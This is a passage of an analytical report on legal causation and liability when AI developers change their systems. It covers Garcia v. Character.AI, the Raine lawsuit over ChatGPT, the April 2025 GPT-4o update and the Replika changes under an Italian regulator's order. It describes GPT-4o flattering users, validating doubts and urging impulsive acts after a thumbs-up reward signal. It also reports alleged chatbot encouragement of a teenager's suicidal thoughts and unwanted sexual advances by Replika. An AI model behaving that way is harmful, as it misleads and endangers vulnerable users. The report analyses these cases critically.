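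In the critical commentary *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the finding of duty to come up again once the companies could present evidence, but it did not come up again before the case ended. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case after the parties agreed to settle, giving them 90 days to finalise the terms.

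No later ruling in the chatbot suits seems to have filled the gap. In April 2026 a federal judge let a case against OpenAI over a murder-suicide go ahead, but Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* shows that the dispute was about whether a similar state court case made it redundant. Several suits against OpenAI are now coordinated in San Francisco Superior Court, as the Tech Justice Law Project records, so a ruling there could affect many families at once. These suits include claims like the Raine family's, which OpenAI answers partly by pointing to the user's earlier suicidal thoughts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

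Until a court decides, an investigator can reasonably apply the risk rule. If the company had a safeguard because some users are suicidal, a suicide after its removal falls within the risk the safeguard was meant to reduce, however free the final choice was. The user's vulnerability supports that conclusion, since vulnerable users were the reason for the safeguard. Whether the safeguard would have saved this person is a separate question of factual causation, and often a harder one.

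Yao reaches a similar conclusion about companion chatbots with a different argument. An employer normally pays for harm that an employee does at work, but not for harm done on a "frolic", when the employee has abandoned the job for purposes of their own. Yao compares a chatbot that moves towards self-harm without any request from the user to an employee on a frolic, and concludes that the user is not responsible and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. The comparison explains why the user is not responsible better than it explains why the developer is liable. A chatbot can't be sued as a human employee can, so the developer's liability has to come from product law, which would apply with or without the comparison.

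### When another company acts in between

When a supplier changes a model, the deployer's decision to keep offering it comes between the change and the harm. The deployer's failure to notice a fault won't usually release the supplier from responsibility, because suppliers can expect that some deployers won't test every upgrade. But the supplier's disclosures matter. Yao points to a prescription drug rule that lets a manufacturer meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctor. By analogy, a supplier that told a clinic exactly which safety behaviour had changed would have a much better defence than one that changed the model under the same name and said nothing.

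*Garcia* also concerns Google, which had not made or distributed Character.AI. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google had supplied essential computing power. The court let her pursue two routes to liability: that Google made a defective component or took a substantial part in building it into the product, and that Google knowingly helped with a wrong. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it, and that developers would respond by refusing to supply outsiders. The court's reasoning is narrower, since it relied on alleged involvement well beyond ordinary supply. The connection can be more direct when a supplier deliberately changes a model, because a supplier that retrains a model behind other companies' products has itself altered all those products.

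### When a regulator acts first

Suppose a regulator gives a companion app twenty days to stop minors having sexual conversations with its chatbots. The company could check users' ages, or suspend the sexual conversation feature only for users whose age it doesn't know. Instead, it removes the feature for everyone overnight, without notice, and an adult user becomes seriously ill.

The order is a but-for cause of the illness, because without it the company would have left the feature alone. If the company had other practical ways to comply, its choice among them is also a but-for cause. If the order had required the company to remove the feature for all users by Friday, the company would have had no lawful way to keep it, and the previous version would no longer be a realistic baseline for judging the company. The investigator therefore has to read the order itself. When a company says "regulatory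 requirements" forced a change, it may mean that the regulator ordered that change, that the change was one of several ways to comply, or that the company was guessing what the regulator might want next. The Italian order that came just before Replika's changes in 2023 raises this problem.

American negligence law makes the same distinction. Under section 16 of the Restatement, a company that obeys a statute can still be negligent for failing to do more, but not for omitting a precaution that the statute forbade. A company that had to remove a feature could usually still choose how to do it, including how much notice to give.

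Regulators rarely pay damages. A lawful and reasonable order creates no wrongful risk, so the regulator isn't liable for harm that results from it. When someone sues a regulator for failing to act, courts often hold that its duty was to the public in general, not to any one person. Governments also have immunities. The US federal government has accepted liability for much ordinary carelessness by its employees, but not for decisions that involve policy judgment. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this exception did not bar a family's suit over a polio vaccine. The family claimed that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the regulations required, which the officials had no discretion to do.

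Having a choice tends to expose a company to liability but protect a regulator from it. Neither result changes the causal finding, and an investigator who leaves the regulator out because nobody can sue it will have an incomplete account of why the change happened.

### Withdrawing protection that people rely on

There is generally no duty to rescue a stranger, and a company that never offered a crisis phone number may not have to start, but removing an existing one is different. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), which argues for a statutory duty of care, points out that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children, and that companies can quietly drop the safeguards they adopt voluntarily. The common law does put some limit on dropping them quietly.

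The classic example is *Erie Railroad v. Stewart* (1930). A train hit a truck Stewart was riding in at a busy crossing, where the railroad's watchman had given no warning until it was too late. Stewart knew about the watchman and relied on him. The court held that a railroad that has taught travellers to rely on a watchman has to use reasonable care in providing the service and give reasonable warning before ending it. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court reasoned similarly about a lighthouse whose light had gone out. The Coast Guard didn't have to provide the light, but once ships had come to depend on it, the Coast Guard had to keep it working or warn them that it wasn't.

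Section 42 of the Restatement makes this a general rule for anyone who takes on a service that they know, or should know, reduces someone's risk of physical harm. They owe that person reasonable care if carelessness would leave the person in more danger than if the service had never existed, or if the person relies on the service. The baseline for the first condition is a world without the system, and for the second it is a world in which the service was still there or the person knew it had gone.

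Suppose a user of the wellbeing app deleted a helpline from her contacts because the app always showed the number. When a change removes the number from the app, she is worse off than if she had never used the app, and she has relied on it. Another user had never seen the number or expected to. The removal may have been a but-for cause of harm to him, because he would have called if the app had shown the number, but he has much more trouble showing reliance. Investigators should ask what users knew about a protection, whether the company encouraged them to depend on it, and what notice it gave of the change.

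Section 42 is less helpful to people who grieve for an artificial companion, because it concerns physical harm. American law limits claims for carelessly caused emotional harm much more strictly, allowing them mainly when the carelessness put someone in immediate physical danger or occurred in a relationship where serious emotional harm is especially likely. A lawyer could argue that selling an artificial companion creates such a relationship. Even if that argument succeeded, the company's duty would be to end the service with reasonable care, not to run it forever.

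### The later fix

If a company repairs a system after it hurts someone, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence bars a plaintiff from using the repair to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. One reason is that companies might otherwise hesitate to make things safer. Another is that a repair proves little about fault, since people also improve things that were already reasonable.

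The rule has limits that matter for AI systems:

- A plaintiff may use the repair for other purposes, such as proving control or, if the company disputes it, that a precaution was feasible. A deployer that says only its supplier could have changed a filter will have difficulty if it changed the filter itself the next day.
- The rule covers only repairs made after the injury in question. If a supplier withdrew a version in May and a clinic's patient was hurt in June by a copy still in use, the patient may point to the withdrawal.
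- It doesn't protect a repair that does harm of its own. Somebody whom a new safety filter has injured can use the filter as evidence, because the filter is the conduct they are complaining about.
- States have their own versions. California's excludes later repairs as proof of negligence, but the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict product liability. That could matter in the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

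None of this binds an investigator outside court, who can still use a rollback as evidence of causation. A rollback that takes an hour also shows that the company could easily have rolled back sooner. But it is poor evidence that anyone should have seen the danger before the release. Investigators should state these inferences separately in their findings, or companies will learn that a quick rollback will be treated as an admission of fault.

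### What new laws say about modified systems

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) deals with changes more explicitly than any of the American rules. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

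Under the general rule, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes that defence where the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as a software update, a missing safety update, or a substantial modification. A developer can't defend against a claim about a bad update by proving that the original version was safe.

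A modification is substantial if it passes the threshold in the relevant product safety rules, which for high-risk AI systems is presumably the AI Act's threshold. Where the rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the risk. The directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly on the market from the time of the modification, including when the modification comes from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. So if a developer substantially modifies a 2025 chatbot in 2027, the chatbot would probably come under the new rules from that point.

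A person who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, legally becomes a manufacturer. They can still escape liability if the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect. This rule could apply to a deployer that retrains a supplier's model for a new purpose. It is more doubtful that it covers the garden chain's one-line edit. The edit raised the risk, but it is hard to say that it changed the assistant's original performance or purpose.

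Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive helps them with presumptions:

- A court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
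- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect.
- It presumes either or both if the technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

Companies may rebut all of these. The first is the most useful for deliberate changes, because companies hold most of the logs and old versions. Yao similarly proposes that American courts could hold missing or selective logs against the party that controlled the logging.

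Under the directive, a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes the injured person, although the injured person's own fault may. The manufacturer has a defence if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. On the usual reading of the similar defence in the 1985 directive, this protects a company only if the law required the defective feature, not if the law merely set a minimum or left a safe way to comply.

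Some harms will be hard to fit under the directive. It covers medically recognised damage to psychological health, which could include a user's depression but probably not ordinary grief. Under its preamble, information isn't a product, so it is arguable whether bad advice from a chatbot is a defect in software or just bad information. The court in *Garcia* drew a comparable line, allowing product claims about the app's design, such as its failure to check ages, but not about ideas or expressions within the app. Goldman calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what the app does. If the harm came from removing a feature, the claimant must also show that the product without it was less safe than people were entitled to expect. That is plausible if the company removed a crisis number, but much less plausible if it removed the chatbot's ability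 to engage in romance.

California's AB 316, already in force, bars the defence that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, so a court can't treat the AI as an intervening actor that relieves the people behind it of responsibility. This matters because, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*, an AI system has no legal duties and can't be sued, so an excuse based on its autonomy would leave some injured people with no one to hold responsible.

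The statute creates no new liability, however, and Yao notes that it doesn't divide responsibility between user and developer. Although a company can no longer argue that the model acted by itself after an update, it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do. How much AB 316 changes in practice will depend on how specifically Californian judges define the risk a company had to foresee. If it is enough to foresee that updates sometimes have bad side effects, the foreseeability argument will usually fail. If the company had to foresee something close to the model's actual answer, the argument will often succeed, and the statute will have changed little beyond the wording of the defence.

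Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, doubts that technology needs such laws, arguing that general tort law is flexible enough for AI and that special rules become outdated and favour large firms. That criticism applies only weakly to AB 316, which removes one defence and leaves everything else to general tort law. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, would instead replace inquiries into causation with strict or no-fault schemes for whole enterprises or sectors, because they argue that nobody can reliably separate human contributions from those of the machine. Injured people might get paid faster under such a scheme. But nobody would need to find out which change had hurt them, so the company might make the same change again.

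## The GPT-4o update and the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and it withdrew the update within days. The update cannot have caused Raine's death, because he died thirteen days before the release began.

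Raine's parents are suing over earlier changes. They say OpenAI weakened its protections for suicidal users in May 2024 and again in February 2025, when it rewrote the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave. The April update may not resemble the chatbot Raine used. OpenAI undid it by restoring the previous GPT-4o, which was the version he had been using unless the company had made some other change since 11 April.

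### Five days of flattery

OpenAI published a fairly candid account of the update a week after releasing it. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, its engineers test many small post-training adjustments separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. The April adjustments were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

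The release began on a Thursday and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company edited the system prompt late that night to limit the damage and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The update as a whole was a but-for cause of the extra flattery. The old version is a realistic baseline because it still worked and OpenAI had considered keeping it. The rollback is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since the edited system prompt was already improving the answers before OpenAI restored the old model, but no other explanation for the sudden change is plausible.

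It is harder to tell which adjustment was responsible. OpenAI's early assessment was that each "may have played a part in tipping the scales" when combined, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.40 higher than a flattering one, the thumbs signal favours the flattering answer by 0.24, and a second new signal favours it by 0.28. If the scores are summed, the candid answer still wins when either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer wins by 0.12 when both are added.

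| New signals in use | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.16 |
| Second signal only | 0.12 |
| Both | −0.12 |

Training still favours candour when only one of the new signals is added but favours flattery when both are, so each signal is a but-for cause. If a third new signal favours flattery by 0.26, any two of the three are enough, as in the pharmacy's update, so training would still favour flattery if one were removed.

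OpenAI's wording fits both structures, as well as a simpler one in which a single adjustment was enough. The company reported that the adjustments had looked beneficial individually, but none of its release tests measured flattery, so an adjustment that caused flattery by itself could have passed them all. To find out which structure is correct, OpenAI would have to train models with different combinations of the adjustments. That is far more work than xAI's experiments on Grok, which only required deleting lines from a prompt. Until somebody does it, the finding should name the release of the update as the cause and leave open what each adjustment contributed.

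The account also describes a change in behaviour but no injury. OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but blaming the update for a particular person's breakdown requires that person's conversations from those few days.

### What OpenAI could have known

Testing before the release gave mixed results. Offline tests (run on prepared questions, without real users) generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, although several were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' response and later called that decision "the wrong call". Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results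 over the testers.

Flattery was foreseeable if, as suggested earlier, the risk is described in the most general terms that somebody could have acted on. "A reward for answers that users like may reward agreement" is specific enough to suggest a test. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but none of this work had become part of the release process.

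It is less clear whether the company could have foreseen serious harm. It wrote that people had used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much less a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But its safety tests already included questions about suicide and health, so it knew that people in trouble were asking ChatGPT such questions.

A test for flattery might not have stopped the release. At the time, OpenAI used its evaluations of some other kinds of misbehaviour, such as hallucination and deception, more to track progress than to block launches, and it might have treated a bad score for flattery the same way. Preventing the release may have required both a test and a rule that a bad result blocks a launch, in which case neither omission alone was a but-for cause. OpenAI later promised both the test and the rule. It is easier to establish that the decision to launch was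 a cause, because the company considered the alternative and rejected it.

### What the rules required

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 and amended their claim in October. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reported their lawyers' view that the case had changed from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct. That could increase the damages, but the lawyers would have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risk and disregarded it.

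In the *First Amended Complaint*, the family's lawyers at Edelson PC allege that OpenAI twice removed protections for suicidal users to keep people talking. The rules they cite are public, so this part of the claim is unusually easy to check.

| Rules | On self-harm | On staying in the conversation | The lawyers' description |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 guidelines | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it | Nothing in the passage the lawyers quote | A ban on any discussion of suicide |
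| Model Spec, 8 May 2024 | The model "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | It "should not change or quit the conversation" | Engagement came first and the ban second |
| Model Spec, 12 February 2025 | The same ban, with added instructions to offer support | It "should never change or quit the conversation" | Self-harm was no longer prohibited content |

The 2022 guidelines did exist, and Fortune (2023) described them at the time, including the instruction to decline inappropriate requests. But the quoted passage covers requests for content that promotes or depicts self-harm. A person who writes that they feel hopeless has not obviously made such a request, so the rule may have been narrower than the lawyers claim.

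Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), neither users nor other companies could override the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm. They could override the instruction to stay in the conversation, which was a default, and the passage containing it referred back to the ban. So the lawyers have the order of priority backwards, at least on paper. Their better argument is practical. Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, told Ostrovsky that contradictory rules given to a computer will cause problems.

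The February revision removed self-harm from the section on disallowed content, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) still contains the ban under a different heading, "Take extra care in risky situations", at the highest level of authority. That section includes an example of the model refusing a request for advice about suicide. The guidance on mental health has a lower level of authority, so the ban should take precedence if they conflict. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the family's side, wrongly describes the ban as "downgraded" to merely taking care. The complaint, by contrast, acknowledges the ban and argues that OpenAI knew it didn't work.

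Other parts did change in the direction the family alleges. "Should not" became "should never", and OpenAI added detailed instructions on showing empathy and helping the person feel heard. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) gave customizability, transparency and intellectual freedom as the reasons for the revision, whereas the family says the reason was engagement. The motive matters for intentional misconduct but not for causation.

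OpenAI published another version of its *Model Spec* (2025) on 11 April, the day Raine died. It kept the February wording on self-harm and mental health, so an investigator can leave this version out.

The lawyers also give two different dates in the complaint for when OpenAI dropped the refusal rule, May 2024 and February 2025. An investigator has to choose one, because the date determines which version of ChatGPT is the baseline.

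### From a rule to a death

The family's claim about the rules holds only if the new rule changed the model OpenAI trained, the changed model gave Raine different replies, and those replies contributed to his death. If any of these is false, this claim fails, though OpenAI could still be liable for something else.

The Raine family's lawyers write that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT through the Model Spec, but publishing a rule doesn't change a model. When OpenAI released the first version in May 2024, it wrote that it had not yet used the document in that form, though parts came from guidance already used in training. In February 2025 it wrote that the models in its products did "not yet fully reflect" the new version. It also reported that its models followed the rules much better than its best system had in May 2024, with considerable room left to improve. The study *SpecEval* (2025) treats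 a model's compliance with its maker's published rules as something researchers have to measure.

The behaviour could even have come before the text. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) states that the company had trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language. If so, flat refusals had largely ended more than a year before the first Model Spec and well before Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024. OpenAI is the defendant, and it published this account on the day the family sued. Running saved models from 2023 and early 2024 on the same messages would show whether the account is true.

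The two alleged changes need different comparisons. Raine started using ChatGPT after the first change, in May 2024, so his own history can't show what his use was like before it. His history does include a period before the second change, but comparing his use before and after requires knowing when OpenAI first put a model trained on the February text into ChatGPT. If that happened after 11 April, the February revision can't have affected him through training.

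The family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged Raine's suicidal thoughts and gave him practical help. Both the 2024 and 2025 rules banned such replies. If ChatGPT gave them, either the instruction to keep talking outweighed the ban, or the model failed to follow its rules.

OpenAI has acknowledged a failure of the second kind. It wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The lawyers call this explanation a distraction and allege that ChatGPT often gave Raine no warning even in a first exchange. Yet some of their own evidence supports it, including OpenAI's later test results, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions in single-question tests and 73.5% in conversations of several turns. The model had evidently learned to refuse such requests, and the lower score suggests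 that this safeguard weakens as a conversation continues, though the longer tests may also have contained harder requests.

Investigators could separate the two explanations by rerunning saved versions of the model, provided that they start each version from the same conversation and compare only the next reply. They could not reliably compare longer exchanges, because Raine would have answered different replies differently and nobody can know what he would have written.

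The complaint uses the phrase "substantial factor", California's usual wording for factual causation, which in most cases gives much the same result as the but-for test. To decide whether the replies caused Raine's death, the investigator has to ask what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused, or had kept sending him to people who could help. According to the complaint, his suicidal thoughts went back years. That makes it harder to show that he would have lived, but a reply can still be a cause of a death if it hastens the death or removes a chance of rescue. *Garcia* left undecided whether the law then treats suicide as an intervening act.

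The old refusal may not have been safer, either. The lawyers cite an open letter from clinicians who want ChatGPT to tell suicidal users that it is not human and direct them to a trusted person or a crisis line. This approach is closer to the Model Spec's instruction to provide crisis resources than to a bare "I can't answer that". A bare refusal would have kept the chatbot from encouraging Raine, but it might also have left him without the number of a crisis line.

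The family also makes a claim that doesn't depend on the Model Spec. The lawyers allege that OpenAI's own detection tool flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing intervened. They argue that OpenAI could have ended the conversations automatically, as they say it did with requests for copyrighted material. This claim compares ChatGPT with a better-designed version of it. Under the two California tests the complaint invokes, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than ordinary consumers expect or if its dangers outweigh its benefits, whether or not anyone changed the product.

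The public evidence supports this claim about the design more strongly than the claim about rewritten rules. If a court accepted the design claim, OpenAI could be liable for the death, but an incident record that attributed the death to a deliberate change would still be wrong.

### From a few dozen chats to 300

The most striking evidence for the February revision is a set of figures about Raine's use of ChatGPT, which *News Alert* gives by month.

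| Month (2025) | Chats per day | Share with self-harm language |
|---|---|---|
| January | A few dozen | 1.6% |
| March | 200 | 11% |
| April | 300 | 17% |

The lawyers describe the increase as tenfold, which is right for the share. If "chats" means messages, the number with such language rose much more, from fewer than one a day to about 50. But the figure of 300 may be a peak, because another paragraph of the complaint gives it as the number of messages Raine sent "in a single day" in his final weeks.

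The table has no row for February, the month of the alleged change, so a rise that began in late January would look the same as one that began the day after the revision. The complaint also alleges that his daily use grew from under an hour in December to nearly four hours in March, but it gives no figure close to 12 February. It alleges that the conversations had already become dangerous by January. A daily count would show whether there was any jump, and OpenAI and the family's lawyers should both be able to produce one.

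Even a jump would have several possible explanations:

- Raine may have been getting worse for other reasons. Someone in growing distress will probably talk about it more, to a chatbot that has changed or to one that hasn't.
- His attachment may have grown with use. The lawyers blame features that GPT-4o had from its launch, including a memory of personal details and a human-like manner, and these could have drawn him in further each month without any new decision by OpenAI.
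- OpenAI may have changed something else in ChatGPT during those weeks, since it updates the model several times a year.
- Nobody would be looking at these figures if he had lived. Working backwards from a suicide, one would expect to find increasing distress in most cases, including those of people who never used a chatbot.

None of these explanations rules out the family's, and longer use may itself be part of how the revision did harm. But the figures are nearly as likely under the other explanations. An investigator might think such a rise was 90% likely if the revision harmed Raine and 70% likely if it had no effect on him. If the investigator initially thought there was a 50% chance that the revision harmed him, the figures should raise that only to 56%.

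Data on other users would be far more informative. OpenAI could compare the share of conversations about self-harm before and after it released the first model trained on the February text, among people who were already regular users. The lawyers allege that internal data showed a sharp rise in such conversations after May 2024, but they do so "on information and belief", meaning they believe it without yet having direct proof.

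### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its answer to the complaint, filed in November 2025, it argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product. It pointed to terms of use that require anyone under 18 to have a parent's consent, forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, and warn users not to rely on its answers as their only source of truth. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that he was taking a medicine that could make them worse, and that GPT-4o had gone through mental health testing before its release.

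In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context, and that its response included "difficult facts" about Raine's mental health and circumstances. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and in December it reported that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

These arguments concern different links in the causal chain. The earlier suicidal thoughts and the medicine bear on the last link, whether he would have died anyway. They don't show that the replies made no difference, and his vulnerability makes the harm more foreseeable.

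The 100 referrals in ChatGPT's replies are good evidence that it had not lost all its protections, which weakens the family's claim that OpenAI dismantled a rule. Their timing would be more useful than the total. If the referrals came mostly in the early months and grew rarer as the conversations got longer, they would support the theory that the safeguards weakened over time. The counts of 100 referrals and 377 flagged messages can both be right, but a reader would need the transcripts to see how the chatbot answered the rest.

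The misuse argument is the least persuasive on causation. OpenAI could expect some teenagers to use ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and the family alleges that their son used it in a reasonably foreseeable way. His conduct may matter when a court divides responsibility, but it doesn't remove ChatGPT's replies from the causal chain.

### The litigation in late 2026

No court has ruled on any of this in the Raine case. In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate twelve suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order, *Order Re* (2026), lists the Raine case among them. The suits came from several counties, and Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the court found common questions of law and fact. The plaintiffs allege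 that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by August Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed four co-lead counsel, a liaison counsel and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases, who are suing Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

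Coordination should help with the first link in particular. Every family needs to know which text OpenAI trained each version on and when each version reached users, so the lawyers can obtain those answers once. Each family will still have to prove how the chatbot's replies affected one person.

The federal murder-suicide case is going ahead separately because the state cases would not resolve all its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Plaintiffs continue to file new suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit over her daughter's death. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

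The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced suits against OpenAI on 14 October, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They filed separately but share lawyers and long identical passages, so their complaints should not be counted as eight independent investigations. Florida and Texas have also sued. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas accuses the company of breaking consumer protection law with a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

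A state that sues over unfair or deceptive practices usually doesn't have to prove that a product caused a particular death, so these suits are unlikely to settle what happened to Adam Raine. They could still reveal OpenAI's figures for all its users, which the families need in order to show that a change in the rules had any effect.

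## Companion chatbots changed under regulatory pressure

The Raine family accuses OpenAI of weakening its protections. A company may also change its system because regulators demand stronger protections, and the change can hurt people who relied on the old version. This happened to users of the companion app Replika in 2023 and to users of several Chinese chatbots in July 2026. In both cases, an investigator has to separate what the regulator required from what the company chose.

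### What the Italian order required

The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, acted against Replika after journalists tested the chatbot and reported risks to children. According to its order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. It did not block anyone, even users who said they were underage, and its replies to those users were wholly unsuitable for children.

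The Garante told Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy as soon as it received the order. Luka faced criminal and administrative penalties if it disobeyed. It had twenty days to report what it had done, which some accounts mistake for the deadline for complying. The order did not cover users in other countries, and it contained no instruction about erotic role-play between adults.

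PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* and giovanh's (2023) *Replika your money or your wife*, a blog post fiercely critical of Luka, describe the weeks around the order. Later dates come from the Garante and news reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Vice reports that Replika has been making unwanted sexual advances to users |
| Late January | Eugenia Kuyda, Replika's chief executive, assures worried users that "we're not taking anything away" |
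| 2 February | The Garante issues its order |
| Early February | Replika starts refusing erotic role-play with users everywhere, without notice |
| 12 February | Kuyda writes that the new filters "are here to stay" |
| 24 March | Luka lets users who joined before 1 February switch back |
| 22 June | The Garante suspends its order on six conditions |
| 10 April 2025 | The Garante fines Luka €5 million |

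Users in Italy lost the most, because they lost their companions altogether and not only the erotic part. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises a letter in which Luka reported that it had promptly blocked the app and the website there. A chatbot can't answer a message without processing it, so Luka had hardly any other way to obey the Garante's order, and it had no time to warn anyone. If an Italian user became ill over the loss, the order was a but-for cause, and Luka could lawfully have done little to change the outcome, except perhaps check ages properly before the Garante intervened.

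Travis Butterworth, who had designated his Replika, Lily Rose, as his wife, lived in Denver, where the order did not apply. Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, reports that he was devastated when the chatbot began to rebuff him in early February. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide hotlines, and one user told Insider, in an interview that giovanh quotes, that the loss had sent him into a depression with suicidal thoughts.

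Luka's behaviour shows that it could have kept erotic role-play for people like Butterworth. Tong's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reports that Kuyda gave earlier customers the old version back while the Italian order was still in force, and conceded that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful". The Garante suspended the order in June on six conditions, which covered the privacy notice, age checks, a waiting period before a rejected minor could try again, users' data rights, a plan for keeping children out, and a way to report inappropriate content. None required Luka to end erotic role-play for adults, although Luka had offered to reopen the Italian service without sexual content.

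According to *AI*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, Luka was fined for failing to identify a legal basis for its data processing, publishing an inadequate privacy policy and having no way of checking ages. The Garante also found the newer age checks deficient. Luka has appealed.

### Would Replika have changed anyway?

The Italian order did not require the worldwide removal but may have prompted it. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) write in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that Luka acted in response to the order. But Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with investors. That same February, she said "No one pressured us at all" in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She explained that generative models had grown from about a tenth of the product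 to about nine-tenths, which made the product harder to control, and that she had never meant to build an adult app.

Luka gave the Garante a different impression. On 31 March it asked the authority to lift the order and listed the measures it had taken regarding the order, including limiting sexual conversations to people who had been users on 1 February. Companies have a reason to present changes as compliance when they want an order lifted and as a matter of principle when customers are angry, so neither statement is strong evidence on its own.

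There is some evidence that Luka had already decided to remove romantic features. The blogger giovanh writes that filters began to interfere with conversations in January and that users were already worried about losing those features. He or she infers that Kuyda's assurance was a lie, told to keep selling subscriptions. It may have been, but a chief executive would also have said the same thing if nobody had yet decided to remove anything. giovanh concedes that pressure from regulators may have led the company to remove them.

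The order's causal role outside Italy depends on which of these accounts is true:

- Luka had no plan, and the order frightened it into acting. The order is then a but-for cause of the removal.
- Luka planned to remove the feature later, and the order made it act in February. This is preemption, as in the clinic example, so the order is still a cause. It may also explain why users got no notice.
- Luka was already introducing the filters when the order arrived. The order then caused the loss of the service in Italy and nothing elsewhere.

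The order and the removal could also have a common cause. The Garante relied on recent press tests and on app store complaints about sexual content, and Luka had been reading the same bad publicity. Kuyda mentioned growing scrutiny of AI as part of the background. This makes the timing of the removal, within days of the order, weaker evidence that the order caused it.

Luka's release history and its internal messages from January would probably show whether the order led to the removal outside Italy. Without them, an investigator can name Luka's decision as the cause of that removal, and the order only as a possible cause of the decision.

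### Measuring the distress

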